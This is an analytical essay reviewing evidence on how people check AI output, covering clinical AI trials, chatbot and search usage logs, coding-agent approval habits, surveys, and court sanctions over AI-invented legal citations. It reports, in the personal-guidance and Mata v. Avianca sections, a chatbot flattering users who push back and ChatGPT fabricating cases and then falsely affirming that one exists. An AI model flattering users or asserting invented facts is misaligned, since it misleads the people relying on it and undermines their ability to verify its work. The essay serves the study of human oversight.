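The skin study removed many of the usual differences between a doctor at work and a patient at home. The physicians were judging photographs of people who were not their patients, and the lay people were judging strangers' moles. If the physicians did resist errors better than the students, accountability for these cases is unlikely to be the reason. But years of being accountable for real decisions may have taught the physicians habits they brought to the experiment, so the effects of training and accountability are still hard to separate.

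Both groups also lost their usual ways of checking. Physicians can normally examine the patient, ask how long a rash has been there and order a biopsy. A person at home can watch whether a mole changes or show it to a doctor. The study measured whether people relied on the AI's advice, not whether they would have verified it if they could have.

For people at home, the direction of an error matters as much as how often they accept one. Someone who wrongly believes that a mole is melanoma will probably see a doctor, who can correct the mistake. But if they wrongly believe it is harmless, they may do nothing, and no one checks the AI's answer. The losses in the table combine both kinds of error, so they do not show how often wrong advice would have left a cancer untreated.

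The two consumer tasks differ too much to show whether lay people take more care over health than over cars. On the last pair of cars, people using the GPT-3.5 tool scored 46 percentage points below those using the search engine. In the skin study, wrong advice with a written explanation lowered accuracy by 21 points. But lay people in the skin study had answered on their own before seeing the advice, while the car buyers formed their opinions using the tool. The tasks also differed in difficulty and in how often the AI was wrong.

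Researchers could separate some of these influences by giving the same person different roles. For example, physicians could assess identical advice about a patient and about themselves, which would change who bears the loss but not their expertise. Researchers could also tell a random half of the physicians and of the public that they would have to defend their answers to a dermatologist. If accountability helps only people who can recognise an error, it should improve the physicians' decisions more than the public's.

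## What people do with deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, people knew they were in a study, and researchers had planted the errors. Records from tools in everyday use show what people do when the work is real. But nobody has marked which outputs are wrong, so the records can't show how often people catch errors. Researchers also have to infer whether anyone checked the output, using evidence such as a changed prescription, a click on a source or an interrupted task.

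### Specialists who read a chatbot's report

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying an AI. Their chatbot, PreA, interviewed patients for about three and a half minutes before they saw a hospital specialist. It then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. From February to April 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with a staff member's help, or go straight to the specialist. (Some participants were relatives or carers answering for the patient.)

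The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each PreA report. Consultations took 3.1 minutes when patients had used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes when they had not.

To test for copying, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier on two-thirds of a set of 876 doctors' notes to tell which came from patients who had used PreA. It had an F1 score of 0.57 on the remaining notes. F1 combines the share of notes labelled as PreA notes that really were with the share of all PreA notes that the classifier found. About 66% of the notes came from PreA patients, so tossing a coin for each note would also score about 0.57, and the classifier did no better than chance (P = 0.81). The two groups of notes also did not differ detectably in how many diagnoses, tests and treatments they listed.

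This is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying, which would probably have left the chatbot's phrasing in the notes. But the researchers showed the report only on the patient's phone, which made copying difficult. A doctor with the report on the hospital computer, next to an empty notes field, might have pasted it in.

The result is much weaker evidence that the doctors checked the report. The notes could look alike because the doctors tested the report against what the patient told them, because they ignored it, or because they accepted its diagnosis and reworded it. Some probably did use the suggestions, since 63 of the 72 specialists who called PreA useful for their decisions named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features.

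In a later comparison, the doctors' diagnoses agreed with PreA's in 67% of cases. They disagreed in no more than 6%, and the rest of the notes had no diagnosis to compare. High agreement would be expected if PreA was usually right, and expert raters did score its reports well above the doctors' notes. The few disagreements would be more informative about scrutiny, but the trial did not establish whether the doctors had caught PreA's errors or made their own.

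Fifteen seconds also understates how much checking was possible, because a specialist who has skimmed the report then spends three minutes with the patient and can ask about the same symptoms again. This checks the history well but the diagnosis less well.

### Clinicians who dismiss warnings

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) is a study of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool is built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up for serious ones. The clinician can ignore the yellow bell but has to acknowledge the red pop-up before continuing, though they don't have to change anything in response.

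Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, the software ran in the background without showing its warnings. The study covered 39,849 visits.

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the tool's last assessment of at least one part of the visit was still red. At the start, the share was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made little difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound.

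It then made the software faster and began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues explained the tool and coached others, and each clinician with access was shown their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Physicians reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 4% fewer treatment errors with the tool in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% fewer in the main period from March.

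Dismissing every warning is a failure of scrutiny, just as obeying every warning is. A clinician who closes each pop-up unread has not checked whether it is right, but would score perfectly in an experiment that measured only overreliance, because they never follow the AI when it is wrong.

However, a clinician who left a visit in red was not necessarily careless. Korom and colleagues point out that clinicians may have missed the alert, not read it, or read it and disagreed. Some filled in records after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so the warning came too late to help much. Some of the warnings were probably wrong. The table shows how often the reviewing physicians found a clinically meaningful error, according to the last colour the tool gave (or would have given).

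| Part of the visit | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests ordered | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Clinicians who ignored a red warning about treatment usually left an error in place, though not necessarily the one the tool had flagged. For diagnosis, the reviewers found no meaningful error in about half of the visits left in red. For tests, the colour made no detectable difference, so clinicians who learned to disregard those warnings may have been right. The reviewers disagreed with one another fairly often, so these percentages are rough.

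The fall from about 40% to 20% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Penda held clinicians accountable for how they used the tool, and that kind of accountability was associated with more checking among the pilots and students in the 1990s experiments. But it also gave clinicians a reason to turn red warnings green whether or not they agreed. By the end, at least a tenth of clinicians left no visits in red. Some of them had probably learned to avoid the mistakes that triggered warnings, since the share of visits that started red also fell, from 45% to 35%. Others may have just been complying. Errors would fall either way if the tool was right more often than the clinician.

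The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians were generally disengaged.

A tool's design also affects how many alerts people dismiss. In early testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a new analysis of a section the clinician was still typing, which produced another pop-up. Penda fixed this and made the tool less likely to flag missing details in a patient's history, because clinicians start to ignore warnings that appear too often. OpenAI funded the study and helped with the analysis, and Penda employed several of the authors, so both had an interest in the tool's success. The study nonetheless describes the poor first month in detail.

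The number of AI-drafted messages that doctors send unedited is a poor measure of how carefully they check the drafts, as were the edits in Biro and colleagues' message simulation. A doctor may send a draft unchanged after reading it carefully, or throw out a good one after a glance. AHRQ notes that clinicians who leave their notes to software may remember less about their patients, so checking may get harder over time if it depends on memory.

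### People who question a chatbot

Users of consumer chatbots can object to an answer in a reply, so their conversations contain some evidence of scrutiny. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, from 20 to 26 January 2026. A Claude model classified which of 11 behaviours each conversation contained. Users checked important facts and claims in 8.7% of conversations, and questioned reasoning from Claude that seemed unsound in 15.8%.

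The true rate of fact-checking could be higher or lower than Anthropic's figure. Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which leaves out everyone who asked one question and left with the answer. That probably makes users look more careful than they are. But the classifier could not detect when a user opened another website or compared an answer with what they already knew. Many of the people in *The Decision to Verify* looked up every question on ordinary websites, which would not appear in a chat log.

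Users checked less when Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, piece of code or app. Claude produced artifacts in about an eighth of the conversations.

| Behaviour | Conversations with an artifact | Conversations without one |
|---|---|---|
| Specifies a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questions the reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Points out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |

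People gave more detailed instructions but questioned the result less. Anthropic suggests that a polished product may look finished, which would fit Stein's argument about fluent text. It also suggests that facts may matter less in designing a web page than in answering a question, and that people may test code or an app by running it outside the conversation. If they do, artifact users may have checked their results more than other users did, and with a better method.

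A second analysis, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), compares how often people pushed back against Claude on different topics. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. People pushed back in 21% of the conversations about relationships, and in 15% on average in other areas.

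ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), a news story on the same research, gives a much lower rate for parenting, 7.9%, although 82% of parenting conversations were rated as high-stakes. At first sight, parents asking about an infant's care seem to scrutinise answers less than people asking about a partner. (ThePrint also puts the overall share of users who question or reject advice at 24%, which is hard to square with Anthropic's 15%, so its figures may use a different definition.)

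But the relationship conversations were also much longer, averaging 22 turns, according to ThePrint, compared with fewer than seven for parenting. Both topics had roughly one conversation with pushback for every 100 turns. Longer conversations give people more chances to object, and objecting makes a conversation longer, so the gap in pushback may have little to do with how carefully people read the answers.

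Pushback is also an unreliable sign of scrutiny. Someone who argues with Claude about a partner knows things about the relationship that Claude doesn't, but may also just want Claude to take their side. Anthropic found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Users who objected were therefore more likely to get a flattering answer, and if they took Claude's change of mind as confirmation, objecting left them worse off.

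In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned another source of support, such as a friend, a professional or a website. The rest may have had such sources without mentioning them. Some people told Claude that they were using it because they could not reach or afford a professional. For them, an error in a medication dose could do as much harm as it would in a clinic, with nobody else to catch it.

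### Searchers who leave the sources unopened

Google's AI summaries include links, so users can check a summary against its source with a click. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing records from 900 American adults who agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of these produced an AI summary.

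When a search page had an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% figure is the closest thing here to a checking rate, because someone who reads a summary and then opens its source can compare the two. It is still imprecise. Pew inferred each click from the next page the person visited and recorded only the first three links in each summary. It also collected the summaries in April by repeating the searches, and Google may have changed some of them in the meantime. Correcting for these problems would probably still leave a low rate.

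The drop from 15% to 8% has a different meaning, because people on a page without a summary usually click to find an answer rather than to check one. A summary makes reading the linked pages optional, as the GPT-3.5 tool did for the people choosing SUVs, and most people skip it.

Searches that produce summaries also differ from those that don't. Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Many very short searches are probably attempts to reach a particular site, which nearly always end in a click. Part of the gap in clicks would therefore exist even if summaries had no effect.

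Pew did not break down clicks by topic, so the data do not show whether people open sources more often when they look up a drug dose than when they look up an actor's age. A low average could be sensible if most searches are like the one for an actor's age.

### Programmers who stop approving each step

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it asks for permission before each edit or command. Users can instead let it work without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. They can interrupt it at any point.

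Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users, using data up to early 2026 on people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

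Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. As they gain experience, they let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Under the cost-benefit model, that could be a good trade. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps to fix a bug. Reading and approving each step for five seconds takes five minutes in total, and many of the steps are hard to judge on their own. Running the program's tests at the end might take one minute and expose most of the faults. The final check then takes less time and catches a larger share of the faults, and if it fails, the programmer can restore the earlier version of the code.

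A test at the end works only for mistakes that can be undone, so it doesn't help if an earlier step deleted a customer database. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If coding sessions are similar, someone who approves every action will see about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one. The research on rare targets would predict poor vigilance under these conditions.

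Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that people approve 93% of permission requests. That number alone proves little, since a careful programmer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were fine. Showing fatigue would require knowing how many of the bad requests people approved.

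A new user who approves every step may therefore be checking less than the log suggests, and an experienced user who approves none may be checking more. But the evidence that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent is thinner than Anthropic's account implies:

- Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Users also interrupted because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%), or because they already had what they needed (7%).
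- An agent that doesn't stop for permission works for longer stretches, which leaves more time in which to interrupt it.
- Both rates are averages over many people. The users who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt.
- Someone who joined after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have differed from other users from the beginning.

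Counting interruptions also leaves out the checks that matter most in programming. A user who waits for Claude to finish, runs the tests, finds a fault and asks for a repair has checked the work without interrupting.

Users may also need to step in less because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Stepping in less may have been a sensible response to that improvement, though staff at the company that makes Claude Code may not be typical of its users.

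In the sample of agents built by other companies, people supervised harder tasks less closely. They had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Checking should be more worthwhile on complex tasks, where errors are presumably more common. But these tasks also involve far more steps, and Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical. It adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who delegate more anyway.

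People with more expertise also seem to delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Experts may give clearer instructions, or they may trust themselves to spot a bad result at the end. In either case, counting how often people step in would make experts look less careful than beginners.

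### Whose behaviour the logs record

These rates can't be compared to show which setting has the most careful users, because the Penda figure is a share of visits, the fact-checking figure is a share of conversations, and the interruption figure is a share of turns. A programmer who interrupts 9% of turns could easily interrupt at least once in most sessions.

Consumer use can be high-stakes. In 2026 Anthropic let research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the non-profit evaluator METR, study samples of its usage data. Benzinga (2026) reports that more than half of the conversations examined involved people delegating consequential tasks. Many people presumably use personal accounts for their jobs.

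Companies also decide what outsiders can see. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes an arrangement in which outside researchers chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings, but received only summaries that Claude had written or counted, never the conversations. Anthropic had the final say over which summaries to release, and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations it reviewed for each team.

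Those redactions probably matter less here than the choice of customers. The samples, of about 250,000 conversations for each team, came from individual Free, Pro and Max accounts. They left out the Team and Enterprise plans and companies that build on Claude, which likely account for much of the work that people must justify to an employer or a client. Such data can show how scrutiny varies among individual users, but not whether professionals at work check more than people at home.

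Anthropic could make that comparison by running the same fact-checking classifier on business accounts and sorting the conversations by how much harm an error would do. Even then, the classifier would miss any checking done outside the conversation, such as a lawyer looking up every citation in a legal database.

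## What people say they check

Logs miss any check that happens outside the conversation, and they seldom show why someone checked. Researchers can ask about both in surveys and interviews. They can also ask one person to compare settings, such as a client report and a recipe, which keeps that person's character and general ability the same. But they have to rely on people's own accounts of what they did.

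### High stakes and suspicious answers

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports an online survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, from December 2024 to January 2025. The researchers recruited them through their own university, LinkedIn and email. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they verified it selectively and 11% said they never did.

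A quarter of participants said that whether they checked depended on the likely consequences of an error. Most of the questions were open, so others may weigh the consequences without mentioning it. Participants tended to check material for a university essay or for work, and to skip checking simple facts and general knowledge. One participant was more likely to check when an error would have a greater impact, when the answer seemed illogical, and when they knew too little to judge it themselves. The first two conditions match the loss (L) and the error rate (p) in the cost-benefit model. The third is harder to fit to the model, because people who know little about a subject need a check more but are also less likely to find the error.

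Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular chatbot users, and 38.9% said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. Yet in the labetalol experiment, a medical question made people only slightly warier than a question about houseplants.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, describe a survey that Google and the Ad Council Research Institute ran in May 2025 with a representative sample of Americans. It included an open question about whether, why and how people check AI output. About 75% of the 890 people who gave usable answers said they checked at least sometimes. Some checked because the output was for work or because an error would embarrass them. One did "not want to send something wrong out to a client". Others didn't check because they used AI only for entertainment, or because checking would cancel out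 the time AI saved.

About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this can fail when an error is hard to spot, as with the wrong labetalol dose.

### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described three tasks each, which gave 936 usable examples, and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They did so to improve their work, avoid harm from mistakes or develop their skills. When they did not, it was often because it hadn't occurred to them, they were short of time, they thought it wasn't their job, or they knew too little about the subject to improve the answer.

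The 59% covers critical thinking of any kind, which here included setting a goal and rewording a prompt as well as checking outputs. Only 114 participants described comparing an output with outside sources, and 23 described examining the references the AI gave, so at most 43% of participants described either check. Lee and colleagues gave everyone examples of critical thinking beforehand, such as verifying that code was accurate. The examples helped people understand the question, but may also have suggested which answer would sound good.

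People who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report critical thinking, while people who were more confident that they could do it themselves were more likely to. Both results fit the cost-benefit model, since people who are confident in the AI expect fewer errors and people who are confident in themselves expect to find errors more easily. Professionals might therefore check more within their own field than outside it, even if the stakes were the same.

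But participants rated their confidence and described their thinking in one survey, after the task. Finding a mistake in the AI's output might have lowered a participant's confidence in the AI. People who think highly of their own work may also describe it more generously.

### Work that leaves the firm

Interviews with small businesses also show the pattern described by the worker who feared sending a client something wrong. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Participants used AI freely for first drafts, but checked more carefully when a document was going to a client or the public and a mistake could damage their reputation. The paper calls the effort of making a draft safe to send "release work".

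A sales and marketing lead looked for references to defend what the AI had written, because the links it supplied led to error pages. At a law firm, a partner told staff to treat AI output only as a starting point and go back to the legislation, while a librarian checked with official publishers whether the law had changed. In both cases, they thought someone outside the firm might challenge the work.

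Most of these people also had a strong personal interest in avoiding mistakes. Twelve of the 27 owned or had founded the business, and 21 dealt with clients. In the model's terms, they bore a large share (s) of the loss from an error. An employee of a large company whose name never appears on the report might feel less pressure, even if the report goes to as many clients.

Before releasing drafts, participants also rewrote them to sound like themselves, and one wanted to make it hard for readers to know that AI was involved. A draft edited this way can still contain a wrong figure. Having a reputation to protect also doesn't give people the knowledge to find errors. One participant had used AI to contribute to a proposal in a field where they had little experience, and another warned that people cannot review what AI writes outside their own expertise.

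The paper appeared in October 2026, but the interviews took place between July and October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. Participants frequently used tools that made up references and lacked recent information. They may check less now if they see fewer errors. The interviews are better evidence of why people check than of how often they do.

### Clinicians who use a consumer chatbot

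Clinicians have strong reasons to check text that will enter a patient's record. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital and its affiliated university between January and March 2026. Fifty-six of them used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, mostly for letters and discharge summaries. Nearly nine in ten of those 56 used ChatGPT, a consumer tool.

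On average, regular users estimated that they verified 70% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. About 64% had encountered at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Users who had encountered one said they verified 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for those who had not.

Finding a serious error may make people more careful, but people who read every line are also more likely to find one. Similarly, regular users who trusted the accuracy of AI more said they verified less (a correlation of −0.31), and Stoiacovici and colleagues note that either could have led to the other.

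Verifying 70% of outputs could be sensible if clinicians skim only the routine ones, but Stoiacovici and colleagues could not tell whether clinicians did this. They recommend comparing drafts with the patient's record to catch omissions.

Half of the staff who did not regularly use AI said they feared legal liability, compared with a quarter of regular users. Some of the people who feel most accountable may therefore avoid AI instead of checking its output more carefully, and a survey of users would leave them out.

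Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports a higher figure: 77% of clinicians verify AI outputs, mostly by consulting databases such as UpToDate and PubMed or by opening the AI's citations. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, so it benefits if clinicians think they need a reference database alongside AI. In the same research, 73% of clinicians were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's clinical validity without an outside source.

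The clinicians' 77% may not be unusual for people who use AI at work. Traficom's *Artificial intelligence is becoming more common in everyday life* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,000 people that the Finnish government agency commissioned in late 2025. Of those who used AI at work or in their studies, 77% said they verified its information against another source. The exact match is a coincidence, and the questions may have differed. But if clinicians were much more careful than Finnish workers and students in general, one would expect their figure to be higher.

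### Consumers who use chatbots for many tasks

F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) seems to show much less checking among consumers. The company surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026, including 280 who did not use chatbots. Among users, 29.9% said they regularly checked answers, 34.6% checked only sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never did. F-Secure combines the last two groups and reports them as 70%. It sells security software to consumers, so it has an interest in showing that they are at risk.

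Nearly 90% of users said checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, so lack of concern does not seem to be the main reason people don't check. When F-Secure asked what stopped them, 37.5% said they had no reliable source to check against, 34.4% said the answer already seemed good enough, and only 19.2% said checking took too long. A hospital doctor with a drug reference on the next screen has a reliable source that many home users lack.

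Almost half of users (47.3%) said that if a response sounded right, they did not question it further. This share rose from 28.6% among those who kept to low-stakes tasks to 59.7% among those who used chatbots freely for many kinds of tasks. It varied less with how often people used chatbots, and was 44.1% among weekly users and 58.1% among those who used them several times a day.

People who kept to low-stakes tasks were not the least careful, so stakes alone did not determine how much people checked. F-Secure suggests that people who use a chatbot for everything may come to see it as generally reliable and stop judging each answer separately. It also suggests the reverse, that people who never checked much were more comfortable using chatbots widely. Cautious people may keep to low-stakes tasks because they don't trust the answers.

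If wider use does lead people to check less, they may have good reason. Someone who has tried a chatbot on many tasks may have learned that it is usually right. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checked at first but became more trusting after using AI for a long time. Such trust could be well founded, or the person could have missed errors.

People who use chatbots widely also have more opportunities to skip a check. Suppose one person asks a chatbot 20 questions a day and checks four answers, while another asks two and checks one. The first person makes four times as many checks but leaves 16 answers unchecked, while the second leaves one. F-Secure surveyed its respondents only once. To find out whether wider use reduces checking, researchers would need to follow the same people as they began to use chatbots for more tasks.

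F-Secure also claims that people do not check more when a task is more sensitive. Its published figures don't establish this, because F-Secure compared types of users, not the same user's behaviour on different tasks. A third of users asked chatbots for personal advice on health, money or relationships, but they may have checked those answers more often than answers to other questions.

### How stated checking compares with actual checking

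These surveys give very different impressions of how much people check, partly because of how researchers grouped the answers.

| Source | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* | 187 users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland | 89% verify always or selectively |
| Kelley and colleagues | 890 Americans | 75% check at least sometimes |
| Traficom | Finns who use AI at work or in their studies | 77% verify against another source |
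| Wolters Kluwer | Clinicians | 77% verify |
| F-Secure | Chatbot users in the United States and Britain | 64.5% check regularly or sometimes |
| Stoiacovici and colleagues | 56 regular users at a Romanian hospital | They verify 70% of outputs |

F-Secure's headline figure, 70%, is the share of users who check sometimes, rarely or never. Kelley and colleagues' 75% is the share who check at least sometimes, so both totals include the people who check sometimes. When F-Secure's answers are grouped in Kelley and colleagues' way, as in the table, the gap is about ten percentage points. Comparing F-Secure's 70% with Wolters Kluwer's 77% does not show that clinicians check far more than consumers.

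Surveys find high rates of checking when they ask about it broadly. *Alignment Debt* surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria and classed them by whether they reported verifying outputs at all. Among those who had found AI unreliable or locally irrelevant, 91.5% reported doing so, compared with 80.8% of the others.

Except for the Romanian estimate, these figures give the share of people who check, not the share of outputs they check (q). If 77% of people each checked one output in ten and the rest checked none, fewer than 8% of outputs would be checked. The gap between the high survey figures and the low rates in usage logs therefore does not prove that people are exaggerating.

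A poor record of catching errors doesn't show that people check less than they say. The American doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages in a simulation caught about a third of the faulty ones. They would have caught about that many if they had checked 70% of the drafts, the rate the Romanian clinicians report, and noticed the error in about half of the faulty drafts they checked.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey in which scientists described one occasion when they had used AI to write code, acknowledges that people may overstate their diligence and that those who wrote brief answers may have left out checks they did make. Exaggeration makes it especially hard to compare settings, because professionals have more reason to exaggerate. A doctor who admits to filing a discharge summary unread is admitting to a lapse in professional duty, while someone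 who didn't verify a film recommendation has nothing to hide. Surveys could therefore show more checking in clinics than at home even if people checked equally often in both.

Memory can also distort the answers. People are more likely to remember the invented reference that nearly reached a client than the dozens of emails they sent after a quick glance. Interviews may therefore make checking sound more eventful than it usually is.

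People also differ in what they count as a check. Among F-Secure's users who checked, 76.8% searched online, but 53.5% relied on what they already knew and about one in five asked the same chatbot again. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 30% of the student comments about verification described going back to the same model, for instance to ask how confident it was or to see whether its answer changed. A changed answer can reveal that the model was guessing, but a model that repeats the same mistake will seem reliable. The results of *The Decision to Verify* suggest that asking a different AI may work better.

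Some people describe their own checking inconsistently. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, some participants said they always verified outputs but also admitted relying on AI summaries uncritically. They may have been thinking of factual questions when they said "always", and may not have seen summaries as something to verify. Checking a summary properly would require reading the full document, which they had hoped to avoid.

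None of these surveys compared people's answers with records of what they actually did. Researchers could ask clinicians and home users how often they check AI outputs, then log their checks for a few weeks with their consent. If both groups overstated their checking by about the same amount, surveys could still show which group checks more. If clinicians overstated it more, surveys would exaggerate how much more they check than home users, if they do check more.

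## Court cases over unchecked AI output

Surveys depend on what people choose to say about their checking. Court records can be more reliable, because a judge can question lawyers under oath about what they looked up. Lawyers have filed AI-invented material in hundreds of known cases, even though litigation has most of the features that should produce careful checking. The lawyer who signs a filing is personally responsible for it, anyone with a good legal database can look up a citation in minutes, and the other side has a strong reason to do so.

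### Mata v. Avianca

In Mata v. Avianca, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. His lawyers replied on 1 March 2023 with a brief that cited several decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) reconstructs what each lawyer had checked.

Steven Schwartz, who wrote the brief, normally practised in New York's state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. He had never used it before and thought it was a kind of "super search engine". ChatGPT gave him summaries and excerpts but no full decisions.

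Schwartz looked up some of the cases in the research service. He found two but could not find one called Varghese, and he cited it anyway. It is unclear from his testimony whether he looked before filing the brief or before a later filing. He told the court it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case.

A failed search is weak evidence that a citation is fake if the database is incomplete. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a citation is fake, and the database lacks half of all real federal cases. Failing to find the case raises that chance only to about 2%. If the database lacked only 1% of real cases, a failed search would raise the chance to about 50%.

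This excuse became much weaker on 15 March, when Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cited cases and listed seven of the missing ones. Schwartz said he still thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to get. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist".

Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. He read it for style and grammar but looked up none of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. He forwarded Avianca's reply to Schwartz without reading it. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, he signed an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared, with excerpts attached. Reading the start of Varghese would have exposed the case as fake, since it begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by another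 man who had been denied boarding by an airline.

LoDuca acted like the second reviewer in the cost-benefit model, who skips a check because a colleague has probably already done it. The court relied on his signature as a safeguard, but he knew less about the brief than the man who wrote it.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. He found that both men had acted in bad faith and wrote that the record would have been quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. He also disbelieved parts of Schwartz's testimony. Lawyers facing sanctions would rather appear confused than dishonest, so their accounts of what they believed at the time deserve some caution.

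### Couvrette v. Wisnovsky

By 2025, lawyers had less excuse for not knowing that chatbots invent cases. *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, follows one dispute through the court's orders. Joanne Couvrette was suing her brothers over the family winery, and ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that she sought $12 million.

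Her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed a brief citing two nonexistent cases in January 2025 and another citing seven more on 4 April. The same day, the defendants identified the first two and suggested that an AI might have hallucinated them. This warning did not lead to an effective check of Brigandi's third brief, filed four weeks later, which cited six more nonexistent cases and included fabricated quotations.

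Brigandi later submitted amended briefs that left out the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up and found no evidence that anyone had verified the amended versions.

Clarke fined Brigandi $15,500, using amounts set by Oregon's appeals court: $500 for each of the 15 fake cases and $1,000 for each of the eight fabricated quotations. He also made Brigandi and a second lawyer pay $94,704 of the defendants' legal fees, and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The plaintiffs have appealed later rulings in the case.

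Clarke explained that a fixed price might not deter lawyers, who "weigh risks and rewards for a living". The cost-benefit model shows why. Suppose looking up a citation costs $25 of a lawyer's time and the court is certain to catch any fake. At $500 per fake case, checking saves money only if more than 5% of the citations are fake. Spreading the whole $110,204 over the 15 fake cases lowers that threshold to about 0.3%. Both thresholds would be higher if some fakes went unnoticed.

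It is unclear who used the AI. Clarke cited evidence, which nobody rebutted, that Couvrette had probably used it herself to draft the briefs, and Brigandi has said he never used AI. If Clarke is right, Brigandi was checking a client's draft and may not have known which parts came from a chatbot. He still had to check the citations because he was presenting them to the court.

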